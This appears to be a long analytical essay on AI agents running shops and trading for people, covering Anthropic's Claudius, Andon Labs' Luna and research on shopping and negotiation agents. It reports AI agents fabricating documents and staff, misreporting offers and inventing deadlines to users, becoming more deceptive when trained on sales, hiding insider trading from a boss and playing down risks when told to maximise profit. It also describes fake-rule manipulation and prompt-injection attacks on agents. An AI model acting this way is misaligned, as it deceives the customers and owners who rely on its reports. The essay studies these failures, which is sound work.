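Anthropic could have separated the two explanations by testing the old model with the new procedures and the new model without them, but it did not run those tests. It also kept adjusting the setup, so the phases were not clearly distinct.

Andon Labs' earlier results show that neither a newer model nor a chief executive agent was enough by itself. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models Anthropic used in the second phase, was also the model that offered the $1 Cybertruck, and one of Andon Labs' August deployments already had a chief executive agent. This makes Anthropic's emphasis on procedures more credible, but the later switch to Sonnet 4.5 could also explain part of the improvement.

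Anthropic acknowledged that its staff, who were the shop's customers, had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, which would have raised margins even if the agent had not improved.

Employees who kept looking for weaknesses still found them. An engineer proposed a contract to fix the price of onions for delivery in January, and Seymour Cash drew up terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents each. If the price rose, the shop would pay the difference. At 80 cents, the highest price Seymour Cash had found, that would have cost $60. The more serious problem was that a 1958 US law bans onion futures, and the agents dropped the plan only when another employee told them so. They could not have learned of this mistake from the shop's accounts, because the contract would have been illegal even if it had made money.

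Claudius had no authority to hire anyone, but when an employee reported shoplifting, it tried to hire that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

### Three weeks in a newsroom

To find customers who were not yet tired of the experiment, Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters test the setups from both phases in their newsroom, where the shop lost more than $1,000.

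According to the Journal's account, quoted by FlowingData (2025), Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, told Claudius that it was breaking a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat. The rule was fake. He demanded that it "stop charging for goods", and Claudius cut every price to zero. Wilkins reports in *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt* that the agent also ordered a PlayStation 5 and live fish, and that the team in charge ended the trial after three weeks.

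Barry convinced the agent that charging money was against the rules by inventing an authority that outranked its profit goal, rather than by haggling over the price of a drink. A procedure for checking costs is little use once an agent believes this. The reporters were trying to break the system, so their success doesn't predict how people in an ordinary office would behave. But the improved margins at Anthropic evidently depended on who the customers were. A shop open to the public can't choose its customers, and one person who finds a trick can teach it to others.

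### A store with a three-year lease

Andon Labs moved on to larger businesses. Fortune (2026) describes stores and cafés in which a lead agent hires people for the physical work and directs other agents that handle purchasing, deliveries and customers.

The best documented case is Andon Market, which opened in San Francisco in April 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company credit card and the goal of making a profit. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff.

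KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Luna failed to schedule any staff for opening day, SFist (2026) reported. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reports that Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. Later that month, Luna's scheduling mistakes closed the store for three days.

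Schäfer, drawing on a report in Der Spiegel, writes in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that by September the store had taken in about $25,000 from 800 products and had just under $62,000 of its budget left. Anthropic's charges for running the AI came to about $26,000. That is $32.50 per product sold, slightly more than the average sale of $31.25, so the store would have lost money even if its goods, rent and staff had been free.

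Luna got little useful feedback from its prices. It charged $48 for a book with a printed price of $25, but a customer who puts the book back leaves no record of why. At first Luna wanted no price tags and expected customers to pick up a telephone in the store and ask. The human staff ignored this and labelled the goods.

### Who pays for Luna's losses

Luna has no money to lose. Andon Labs provided the budget, signed the lease and employs the workers, whose pay is guaranteed. Yet in a post published under its name, *On Running a Real Business*, Luna wrote that it was responsible for the store's outcomes, including any failure.

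The $100,000 limit is also looser than it seems, because Andon Labs would still owe the remaining rent on the shop if the budget ran out. Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* put the rent at about $7,500 a month, or $270,000 over three years.

The remaining balance probably leaves out some costs as well. Four months of rent, the AI charges and the $15,000 that Luna had spent on stock by April add up to about $71,000, before any wages. With $25,000 of revenue, the balance would be $54,000, not $62,000. These figures come from different reports and dates, but they suggest that Andon Labs pays some of the bills separately.

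At the reported rate of about $9,500 a month, the remaining budget would last about six more months. Andon Labs also doesn't need the store to make a profit, since the losses pay for research and publicity, and its founders never expected the business to make much money. An owner who had put their savings into the store would have stronger reasons to replace the manager.

### A lenient manager

Luna treated one employee much as Claudius had treated its customers. The employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, sometimes leaving the store closed for hours. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it. For months, Stan reports, it only gave warnings and arranged extra training. In August, Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and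 carried it out.

Each late opening cost the store sales, but the lost sales did not prompt Luna to act. Its principal did.

OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, reports that an AI store manager made false statements about the store, surveilled employees and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan because of a system error.

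*Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona, the AI agent that manages its café there. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas responded by putting its worst purchases on a shelf that customers could see, and called the shelf the "Hall of Shame".

### Too generous or too ruthless

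Claudius and the agents in Vending-Bench had nearly the same job and goal, but they failed in opposite ways. Claudius gave refunds and discounts to people who weren't entitled to them, while Claude Opus 4.6, in Vending-Bench, refused to refund a customer for an expired Snickers bar.

Newer training may explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it. Luna's model is from the same generation as Opus 4.6, yet Luna put up with a late employee for months. The simulation's instructions also encouraged ruthlessness, while Luna and Claudius dealt with real people who could argue back. No one has run the same model under the same instructions in both settings.

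The two kinds of failure have very different consequences in a market. An agent that gives its goods away harms its owner, and it has to stop when the owner's money or patience runs out. An agent that keeps money it owes to customers harms them instead, and the money helps it stay in business. Owners who choose agents by their profits will therefore tend to replace the first kind and keep the second. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, sees developers moving in the same direction. He said Luna's experience did not show that an AI boss would be more ruthless than a human one, but warned that models are "increasingly being trained to be more ruthless and follow goals" (Barmann, 2026, *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*).

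The agents were generous, but they still deceived people. When an Andon Labs employee asked for a safety inspection report that did not exist, one vending machine agent invented it, complete with findings and a link. When he asked who made sure that prices were fair, an agent running on the same model made up a pricing team with four named members. Andon Labs found that practically all the deception in its machines consisted of agents inventing things to please customers, whereas agents in the simulation lied to get better prices.

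Rules can help with both problems, but owners have much more reason to fix the one that loses them money. Anthropic made Claudius check its costs because the shop was losing money. The owner of a machine that pays almost no refunds would see only a healthy balance, and treating customers fairly would reduce it.

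## AI agents that buy and sell for people

Anthropic saw from its shop's accounts that its AI shopkeeper was losing money, and it changed how the agent worked. But when an agent buys or sells for a customer, the customer bears the cost of a bad deal, so market discipline depends on the customer noticing that cost and switching to a better agent. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested whether people notice by giving them agents of unequal quality and asking how satisfied they were.

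### An office market with unequal agents

In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office and gave each a $100 budget. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices and in what negotiating style. Their answers became the instructions for agents that posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, and nobody could intervene once trading began.

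Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two of them, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets led to real exchanges, and participants did not know which one until they had answered a survey. Agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

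| Measure | Result for people with the stronger model | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed | 2.07 more per person | 0.1% |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | 3% |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | 1.5% |
| Satisfaction with each deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 38% |
| Preferred results, among people who had each model once | 17 of 28 preferred the stronger model's | 35% |

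The average item sold for about $20, so the weaker model cost its users 12–13% on a typical deal. It sold one broken folding bike for $38, while the stronger model sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. These estimates cover only completed deals, and Anthropic notes that they may be too high if the stronger model was also better at finding good opportunities.

Participants nevertheless rated the two models' deals as about equally fair, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. The scale ran from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), so an average near 4 could also result from some deals being unfair in opposite directions.

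### Losses that customers do not notice

The survey was too small to show that people cannot tell a good agent from a poor one. At least 20 of the 28 people had to prefer the stronger model's results for the preference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Even if 70% of all people preferred those results, a survey of 28 would reach that threshold only about half the time.

But Anthropic showed the participants the results of all four markets, and 11 of the 28 still preferred what the weaker model had achieved. Ordinary customers see only one price and never learn what another agent would have got. They would notice if an agent bought something they already owned, as one participant's agent did with a snowboard, but they could easily miss an overpayment of $2.45 because the price would look ordinary.

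Chance variation in prices also makes the difference hard to notice. Opus sold 44 items in one of the two mixed markets that Haiku sold in the other, and Opus got $3.64 more per item on average. Anthropic's test result implies that this gap had a standard deviation of about $9 across items. A person would therefore have to sell about 25 items through both agents to distinguish the average gap clearly from chance, and outside an experiment nobody can sell the same item twice.

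When customers don't notice their losses, the worse agent can even have an advantage. Suppose one service uses a weak model and charges $5 a month, while another uses a strong model and charges $10. A customer who makes four deals a month gains about $10 more with the strong model, so it is worth the extra $5. If customers can see only the fees, they will choose the weak model, and services will compete on fees rather than on the quality of their deals.

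How developers make money could add to the problem. A human estate agent who works on commission earns more when the house sells for more. Shahidi and colleagues expect some AI agents to be free and funded by advertising, and others to charge subscriptions or fees per use. The developer's income would then not depend directly on whether the customer got a good price.

Independent tests could compare agents for customers, much as Anthropic did for its employees. Shahidi and colleagues expect strong demand for such benchmarks, though they think consumers will rightly worry that developers will train agents to do well on the tests.

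### Instructions and supervision

A customer who notices a bad deal still has to work out whether the agent or the instructions caused it. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra had people write negotiating instructions for agents that would buy and sell a used Toyota Camry. Without a deal, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a price of $20,000 would leave each side $2,000 better off. Participants earned a bonus based on how well their agents did in both roles, and they could test their instructions as often as they liked.

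*Agentic Interactions* (2026) found that when people with the same goal instructed AI agents to negotiate for them, results varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves. The text of the instructions explained about 63% of the variation and the writers' personal characteristics about 17%, while better models made little difference. The researchers call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency".

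A buyer in this setting may also be pleased with a poor result. If the agent pays $21,500, the buyer saves $500 compared with the dealer and may never learn that the seller would have accepted just over $18,000.

In Project Deal, the model mattered and the instructions did not seem to, which is nearly the reverse of what the car study found. People who told their agents to bargain aggressively did not pay less. They sold items for about $6 more, but almost all of that came from higher asking prices. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic tested only whether instructions were aggressive, while the car study measured everything that people had written. A user whose agent performs poorly might still switch to a better model and see no improvement.

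Staying involved during the negotiation helps, but only if the user contributes something. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 11,200 negotiations with eight models, in which another language model played the user. An active user raised that side's payout by an average of 13.7%. A user who took part only in an opening consultation raised it by 7%, and one who sent only neutral messages such as "I'll leave it to you" did not raise it.

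In 14.3% of games, the agents also misled or pressured the user they represented. One reported an offer of $52 when the other side had offered $48. Another said it would close the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit. Users could not read the messages between the two agents, so they could not check these claims. Pan and colleagues found no correlation between such behaviour and payouts, so a customer could not detect it from the agent's financial results.

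### A marketplace that rewards the fastest reply

Agents that compared sellers carefully could protect even customers who never switch agents, because competition would then keep prices down. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated marketplace that Microsoft built to study this. Some agents represented businesses, and others represented customers who wanted, for example, a particular Mexican dish at a restaurant with live music. The customers' agents could search, ask questions, receive offers and pay. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

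The researchers scored each purchase with a simple formula:

customer's gain = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for, and 0 otherwise. A customer who pays $12 for a meal worth $20 gains $8, but loses the whole $12 if they asked for live music and the restaurant has none.

When the search tool returned the three businesses that matched best, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total gain. With an ordinary text search, the leading models did worse, though better than a buyer who picked the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and ignored the amenities. When the list of results grew from three businesses to 100, total gains fell by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see.

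Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, accepting it in 60–100% of cases. The models rarely accepted the third offer. Suppose three restaurants offer the same meal, which is worth $20 to the customer and costs $7 to make, and agents accept the first offer 90% of the time, the second 7% and the third 3%.

| Restaurant | Price | Customer's gain | Sales per 100 customers | Profit |
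|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies first | $14 | $6 | 90 | $630 |
| Replies second | $10 | $10 | 7 | $21 |
| Replies third | $8 | $12 | 3 | $3 |

Customers gain an average of $6.46, about half of what they would gain if every agent found the $8 meal. Undercutting brought the price down to cost in the example with two sellers and ten buyers, but here the cheapest restaurant can't win customers by cutting its price to $7.50, because most agents pay before they see its offer. It would do far better to buy faster software, reply first and charge $14 itself.

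A preference for whatever comes first is less harmful when the agent can see all the options at once. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of shopping agents, found that they chose the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials. But for models whose choices depended on price, being first offset a price difference of at most 3.2%, so position mattered mainly when prices were nearly equal. For two models whose choices depended little on price, it offset a difference of more than 80%. A marketplace could therefore remove much of the advantage of speed by collecting offers for a minute and delivering them together, provided the agents choose based on price.

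Bansal and colleagues also tested whether businesses could manipulate the agents through the way they described themselves. Some descriptions contained fake awards, invented reviews or warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used prompt injection, hiding commands in text that an agent reads, such as an order to always choose one restaurant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts. GPT-4o and two small open models were vulnerable, and prompt injection often redirected all their payments to the manipulative business.

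All these models are at least a year old, and newer ones may compare offers more thoroughly. The market was also static, since neither customers nor businesses learned from earlier purchases. Restaurants therefore could not lose their reputations for claiming fake awards, and customers could not replace agents that were easily deceived.

### How price competes with labels and position

Even when agents see every product together, they don't choose on value alone. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online store and randomly varied each product's position, price, rating and labels. The table shows how such changes affect a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The effects of the price cut are calculated from the study's estimates.

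| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price cut of 10% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" label from the store | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

The store's label was worth far more to a seller than a 10% discount. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the buyer, a seller with the label could raise its price by 92% without losing sales. A seller whose product moved from the second row of the page to the first could roughly double its price with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, also without losing sales, but could raise it only about 17% with Gemini.

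The agents were about as sensitive to price as human shoppers. A 1% price increase reduced a small seller's sales by about 1.6% to 2.2%. A seller with only buyers like these would charge between 1.8 and 2.6 times its unit cost, according to the standard formula for the most profitable price. Such agents would not make sellers compete harder on price than human shoppers already do.

Customers can partly change how the agents choose by giving them instructions. An instruction to ignore position had little effect, but when Allouah and colleagues told the agents to prioritise price, the agents became much more sensitive to price and less influenced by the store's label.

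Sellers can adapt too. The researchers had another AI agent rewrite one product's description without inventing features. In three quarters of cases the change had no clear effect, but it raised one phone cover's market share by 23.6 percentage points. New versions of a model could also shift sales sharply between products. A seller whose sales collapse after such an update learns little about what customers want, so profits and losses become less useful feedback for sellers as well.

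A later poster by the same team, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, covers Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro and reports the same general pattern, in which agents prefer cheaper and better-rated products, favour the store's picks and avoid sponsored ones.

### The case for sharper competition

The optimistic argument is that agents limit what shops can charge by making it cheaper to compare prices. If checking another shop takes time worth $2 to a customer, a shop can charge up to $2 more than its rival before the customer has reason to look elsewhere. If an agent can check for two cents, the shop can charge only up to two cents more. Shahidi and colleagues add that agents can request many quotes at once and keep bargaining for months, because running them costs so little. They expect the clearest gains where firms profit from customers' mistakes, such as choosing a phone contract that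 does not suit how they use their phone.

Some evidence suggests that AI agents could improve competition even though they favor products placed high on the page, because human shoppers favor those products more. Wadi and Ma, in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five language models with data on real shoppers. The agents searched more widely, and although a low position on the page made them less likely to inspect a product, the effect was smaller than for people.

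The internet largely failed to eliminate price differences between sellers, although many economists had expected it to do so by making products easier to find. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that AI agents could increase those differences by matching people more closely with products that suit them, since a customer who has found an ideal product is less willing to switch to a cheaper one. Sellers may also make their prices harder to compare.

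*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) gives another reason why wider search may not lower prices. In its model, an AI assistant shows each customer the two most suitable of three products, which differ in quality. The middle product appears beside the best one for some customers and beside the cheapest one for others, but it has a single price. Suppose 100 customers would pay $50 for it and 60 others would pay only $30. Selling only to the first group brings in $5,000, while cutting the price to $30 for everyone brings in $4,800. The seller therefore keeps the price at $50, even though the assistant has brought it more potential buyers. The assistant can lower or raise prices, depending on which products the platform already sold.

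In the model, some customers also switch from the best product to the middle one because the price difference stands out when the two appear together. They give up more in quality than they save, and would struggle to notice the loss. This can happen even when the assistant ranks the products correctly and the best one has become cheaper.

Who supplies the agent may matter more than how widely it searches. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that customers bring from agents that a shopping platform provides, and a platform's agent may steer people towards whatever earns the platform most. Allouah and colleagues' agents worked only for the buyer and avoided sponsored products. Shopifreaks' *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026) reports on a test by researchers at Princeton and the University of Washington, who gave 23 models flight bookings in which the platform's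 interests conflicted with the user's. By contrast with Allouah and colleagues' agents, 15 of these models each favoured a more expensive sponsored flight in over half of cases.

People can be steered in the same way. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 participants. A persuasive chatbot led many more people to choose sponsored e-books than ordinary search placement did. When participants could then keep the book or take $1, their choices did not differ significantly between the groups. The chatbot may have done its users little harm, or the test may have been too crude to detect the harm.

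### Shopping agents in use

Companies have deployed such agents widely, but the public figures mostly measure how often people use them. Guo and colleagues cite Adobe data showing that visits to US shopping sites from AI tools rose by 693% in the 2025 holiday season, from a small base. State of AI's *Agentic commerce* reports that Salesforce attributed about 20% of online sales worldwide that season to the influence of AI, but that agents completed only "a sliver" of purchases themselves. So in most cases a person still saw the price and decided whether to pay it. Neither figure measures whether customers paid less or changed agents after a bad purchase.

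Amazon's agent can already buy from many shops besides Amazon's own. Guo and colleagues report that Amazon lists more than 100 million products from over 400,000 outside merchants, and that its Buy for Me feature can purchase tens of millions of these products for customers. This gives customers the wider choice that the optimistic argument requires, but Amazon, which owns the agent, also competes with those merchants.

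## Honesty when an AI agent is rewarded for sales

A shopping agent can choose well only if the descriptions it reads are true, and sellers can use AI agents to write those descriptions. In Vending-Bench, agents lied to suppliers when only their bank balance counted. Researchers have since tested two ways that rewarding success could make an agent less honest. A developer can train a model on customers' choices, or a company can tell an existing model to make a profit.

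### Training on customers' choices

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models to write sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon. Each model wrote two pitches for each product, and 20 simulated customers commented on them and each chose one. GPT-4o mini played all the customers, giving each a different personality.

The researchers compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate the pitch that most customers preferred, along with the reasoning that had produced it. In text feedback, it also learned to predict the customers' comments. Neither method rewarded accuracy, although the model's instructions told it to be truthful.

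El and Zou then tested the models on 1,024 new products. GPT-4o compared each pitch with the product description and flagged misrepresentations.

| Model and training method | Contests won against the untrained model | Pitches flagged before training | Pitches flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
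| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

According to the paper's summary, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. These figures come from different training methods, and the 6.3% is a lead in head-to-head choices, not a change in sales volume. The 14% rise is about three more flagged pitches per thousand. Qwen's flagged pitches rose by 40–57%, but it won almost no extra customers.

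The measure of deception is also rough. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material, so the claim was invented but could still be true. El and Zou checked GPT-4o's labels for 20 sales pitches by hand and agreed with 18. Twenty pitches are too few to rule out a 1% false alarm rate, and at that rate a large share of the flags could be wrong, because GPT-4o flags only 1–3% of pitches. The rise in deception appeared again, averaging 18%, when the researchers described the simulated customers by traits such as age and income.

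The sales gain carried over to people, who preferred the trained Llama model's text in 520 of 925 comparisons. But the training rewarded only the sale, and no one in the experiment received a product. A real customer whose case turned out not to be silicone could return it or leave a bad review, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise invented claims.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), a later study, found a larger effect with a more direct reward. Two small Qwen models learned by trial and error, rewarded only for how far they shifted a listener's belief. After training, they used over 25% more manipulative or otherwise misaligned strategies and more than four times as many fabrications.

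### An ordinary instruction to make a profit

*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested whether an instruction alone could change a model's judgement. Eight models reviewed documents for a fictional maker of cleaning products. In one document, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator noted that the total was still below a reporting threshold.

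Some prompts included an extra paragraph that began, "Your primary objective is to maximize Meridian's profitability," and warned against both reporting routine matters and missing serious ones. With this paragraph, the share of responses that accepted the reassurance rose by 6.8 percentage points, and recommendations to inform the board fell from 74.4% to 60.5%. The models still acknowledged the risk in over 99% of cases, but they more often used profit as a reason to dismiss it.

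So's study measured how models report risks to their own company, which is different from lying to customers. Such reporting still matters for market discipline, because owners cannot prevent a loss if their agent leaves out the warning signs.

The effect was about 21 points for OpenAI's o4-mini and 12 for DeepSeek-R1, but close to zero for Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3. In a small follow-up, the effect for o4-mini dropped from about 20 points to 3 when the model reasoned at greater length.

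It is debatable whether this is a failure or just obedience. According to So, it is a failure, because an obedient model would have become more cautious when told just as forcefully to prioritise safety, but that instruction made no difference. However, the models' instructions already included a policy of reporting worrying safety trends to the board, so a safety goal may have added little. The documents were also deliberately ambiguous. When a danger was clear, every model reported it, whatever its instructions.

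In the best-known early experiment of this kind, from 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 play an investment manager under pressure to perform. It traded on an insider tip and then hid this from its boss. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) objects that GPT-4 was continuing a story its prompt had set up, and that the experiment therefore doesn't show that the model had formed its own intention to deceive.

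Newer models differ greatly in how much they deceive customers when they have a business incentive but no instruction to lie. According to *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 almost never deceived customers in most of the areas tested, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro deceived them much more widely.

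Encouraging an agent to be ruthless may not make it more successful. In a bidding simulation in *Evolving Deception* (2026), one group of strong models won 80% of the time when their instructions didn't mention deception and 66% when the instructions allowed it. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) reports that pressing a seller to make more profit reduced its average profit from 57.5 to 33.8, though this test covered only six conversations.

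### A price war that bankrupts the sellers

Competition for sales can also ruin the sellers. In most of the pricing experiments, AI agents kept prices too high, but in the market that Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) created for *Agent Bazaar*, many agents cut prices until they went bankrupt.

Five firms sold the same product for a simulated year. Each started with $500 and paid $1 per unit plus $2 a day in overheads. Customers compared a few firms and bought from the cheapest. If 30 customers a day each buy one unit and split evenly between the firms, each firm sells six units and needs to charge $1.33 to break even. At $1.20, it loses 80 cents a day even though it sells each unit for more than it paid.

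The table shows the results when each customer compared three firms.

| Model running the firms | Firms that went bankrupt | Final price, as a multiple of unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 3.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.9 |

The Gemini firms undercut one another until prices fell below the unit cost. After most had failed, the survivor charged more than three times its unit cost. Losses removed the firms that priced too low, as in Alchian's account, but their failure also ended the competition that had protected customers.

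Two features of the simulation make this outcome more likely. No new firm could enter, although a price of $3.40 for something that costs $1 would normally attract one. The profit formula also deducts 5% of a firm's cash in every period. If a period is a day, a firm that did nothing would go bankrupt after about 51 days, compared with 250 without the deduction, so firms could not save enough to survive a price war.

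Giving customers more choice made the collapse worse. When customers compared all five firms, more than 65% of firms failed whichever model ran them, even when all five had instructions designed to prevent a price war. The instructions were never to sell below cost and not to follow rivals' price cuts, and five human managers who agreed to follow them would be running a cartel. They worked better when customers compared three firms, reducing bankruptcies among the Gemini firms from 87% to 7%.

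### Fraud under new names

Karten and colleagues used a second market to test whether buyers could protect themselves from a dishonest seller. Twelve accounts offered used cars to 12 buyers over 50 rounds, and a single agent secretly controlled three, six or nine of the accounts. The agent's fixed role was to defraud buyers by selling poor cars as better ones. A poor car was worth $5,000, so a buyer who paid $30,000 for one described as good lost $25,000.

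Buyers could see each account's rating, which was the share of its last ten votes that were positive. When a rating fell below 30%, the fraudulent agent abandoned the account and opened a new one with a starting rating of 80%. Computer scientists call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack.

The agent took less than 5% of sales revenue with three fraudulent accounts and 10–17% with nine. Those nine accounts made up three quarters of the sellers, so buyers avoided much of the fraud. But their purchases also fell from about ten a round to six. Honest sellers had nearly perfect ratings and fraudulent ones averaged 40–50%, but buyers did not use this difference consistently. When there were six fraudulent accounts, instructions to check the price, description and rating against one another cut those accounts' share of revenue by about 30%.

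Identities that are easy to create are a recognised problem in real markets for AI agents. *AgentValve* (2026) notes that the ERC-8004 standard for registering agents and recording their reputations lists Sybil attacks, in which one party uses many identities, as a security risk.

In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) propose basing ratings on payments instead of reviews. A seller's rating depends on whether a chain of payments connects it to businesses the buyer already trusts, so fake accounts that pay only one another gain nothing. The researchers simulated attacks using records of 66 million payments by agents, which averaged about 9 cents each. Manipulating the ratings cost attackers 20% of the affected buyers' total spending, and was about 23 times harder than under a standard method based on similarities between buyers.

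### Reputation and verification among people and language models

A reliable reputation helps only if buyers act on it. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, repeated a 2011 experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter with GPT-5.1 in place of people. As in car repair, the expert knows what is wrong and the customer doesn't. A $2 treatment fixes only minor problems, while a $6 treatment also fixes serious ones. An expert can cheat by giving the $2 treatment to a customer with a serious problem.

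Four experts competed for four customers over 16 rounds. In some markets, customers could recognise experts they had used before, so experts could build reputations. In others, customers could verify which treatment they had received, so an expert could not give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. The table shows how often experts chose the cheap treatment for a serious problem.

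| Market rules | People | GPT-5.1, no stated goal | GPT-5.1, told to maximise its own payoff | GPT-5.1, told to care only about fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 73% | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| Reputation | 64% | 87% | 100% | 5% |
| Verification | 53% | 100% | 97% | 0% |
| Both | 36% | 99% | 100% | 2% |

Reputation and verification made people considerably more honest but had little effect on GPT-5.1. One sentence about its goal nearly eliminated this kind of cheating. The customers, which were also GPT-5.1 agents, focused mainly on price and kept returning to experts who cheated them. In the market with reputation and self-interested experts, the four customers together earned $55 on average, compared with the $102 they would have earned by never visiting an expert.

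The effect on the market as a whole was even less predictable. Verification raised the share of possible gains achieved from 13% to 34% for people, but lowered it from 47% to 9% for GPT-5.1 with no stated goal. Reputation raised the share from 47% to 78% for GPT-5.1 with no stated goal, but lowered it from 50% to 19% when experts maximised their own payoff.

These shares are only a rough guide. A customer and expert together gain $6 on average if the expert treats honestly and $3 if the expert always uses the cheap treatment, while a customer who stays away gets $1.60. Constant cheating should therefore limit the market to (3 − 1.6)/(6 − 1.6), or 32%, of the possible gains. Some markets with near-constant cheating exceeded 32%, perhaps because they happened to have fewer serious problems. Erlei and Meub also tested only one model, with 15 markets for each set of rules.

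Liability had a clearer effect. In separate one-round markets, most GPT-5.1 customers stayed out when neither liability nor verification applied. When liability required experts to fix the problem, every customer took part, though self-interested experts still overcharged.

### Warranties that pay the buyer

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar protection in an online market run by GPT-4o agents. A seller earned $4 on a good product, $1 on a poor one described honestly, and $6 on a poor one described as good. To offer a warranty on a product advertised as good, the seller had to deposit $8. A deceived buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and receive the deposit, which turned the seller's $6 profit into a $2 loss. If buyers challenge a share q of false claims, cheating earns an average of 6 − 8q dollars. Selling a good product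 honestly therefore pays better once buyers challenge more than a quarter of false claims.

| Average over five runs | Reputation only | Reputation and warranties |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of misdescribed products | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| All sales | 357 | 462 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Misdescribed products fell from about 13% of sales to 3%, and both sides gained. Warranties can also deter sellers who are about to leave and no longer need a good reputation, because a deposit is at risk even in the last round. When the researchers questioned sellers in the reputation-only market, all of them planned to exploit the end of the game, and 63% planned to exploit the option to return under a new identity.

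The researchers then sent sellers messages about rising fees, debts or a price war. Warranties kept misdescribed sales at zero under fee pressure and at one under debt pressure. They gave little protection in the price war, where there were 8.0 such sales with warranties and 9.8 without.

Lei and colleagues attribute this to squeezed profit margins, but the platform fixed all prices in the simulation, so the messages did not change what sellers earned. Even a real price cut would not change the trade-off, because cheating saves $2 in production costs at any price and a successful challenge costs $8. Talk of a price war may have been enough to make sellers cheat against their own interests. The results also varied so much between runs that chance could explain part of the difference.

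### Penalties when the platform cannot check the truth

A warranty works only if someone can establish whether a claim was false, and a platform often can't check whether a product is organic or clinically tested. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a penalty that relies only on complaints. In their simulated market, AI merchants were told to be honest, but 63–80% of the features they added to listings were unsupported. AI buyers preferred a listing with one invented feature at least 80% of the time.

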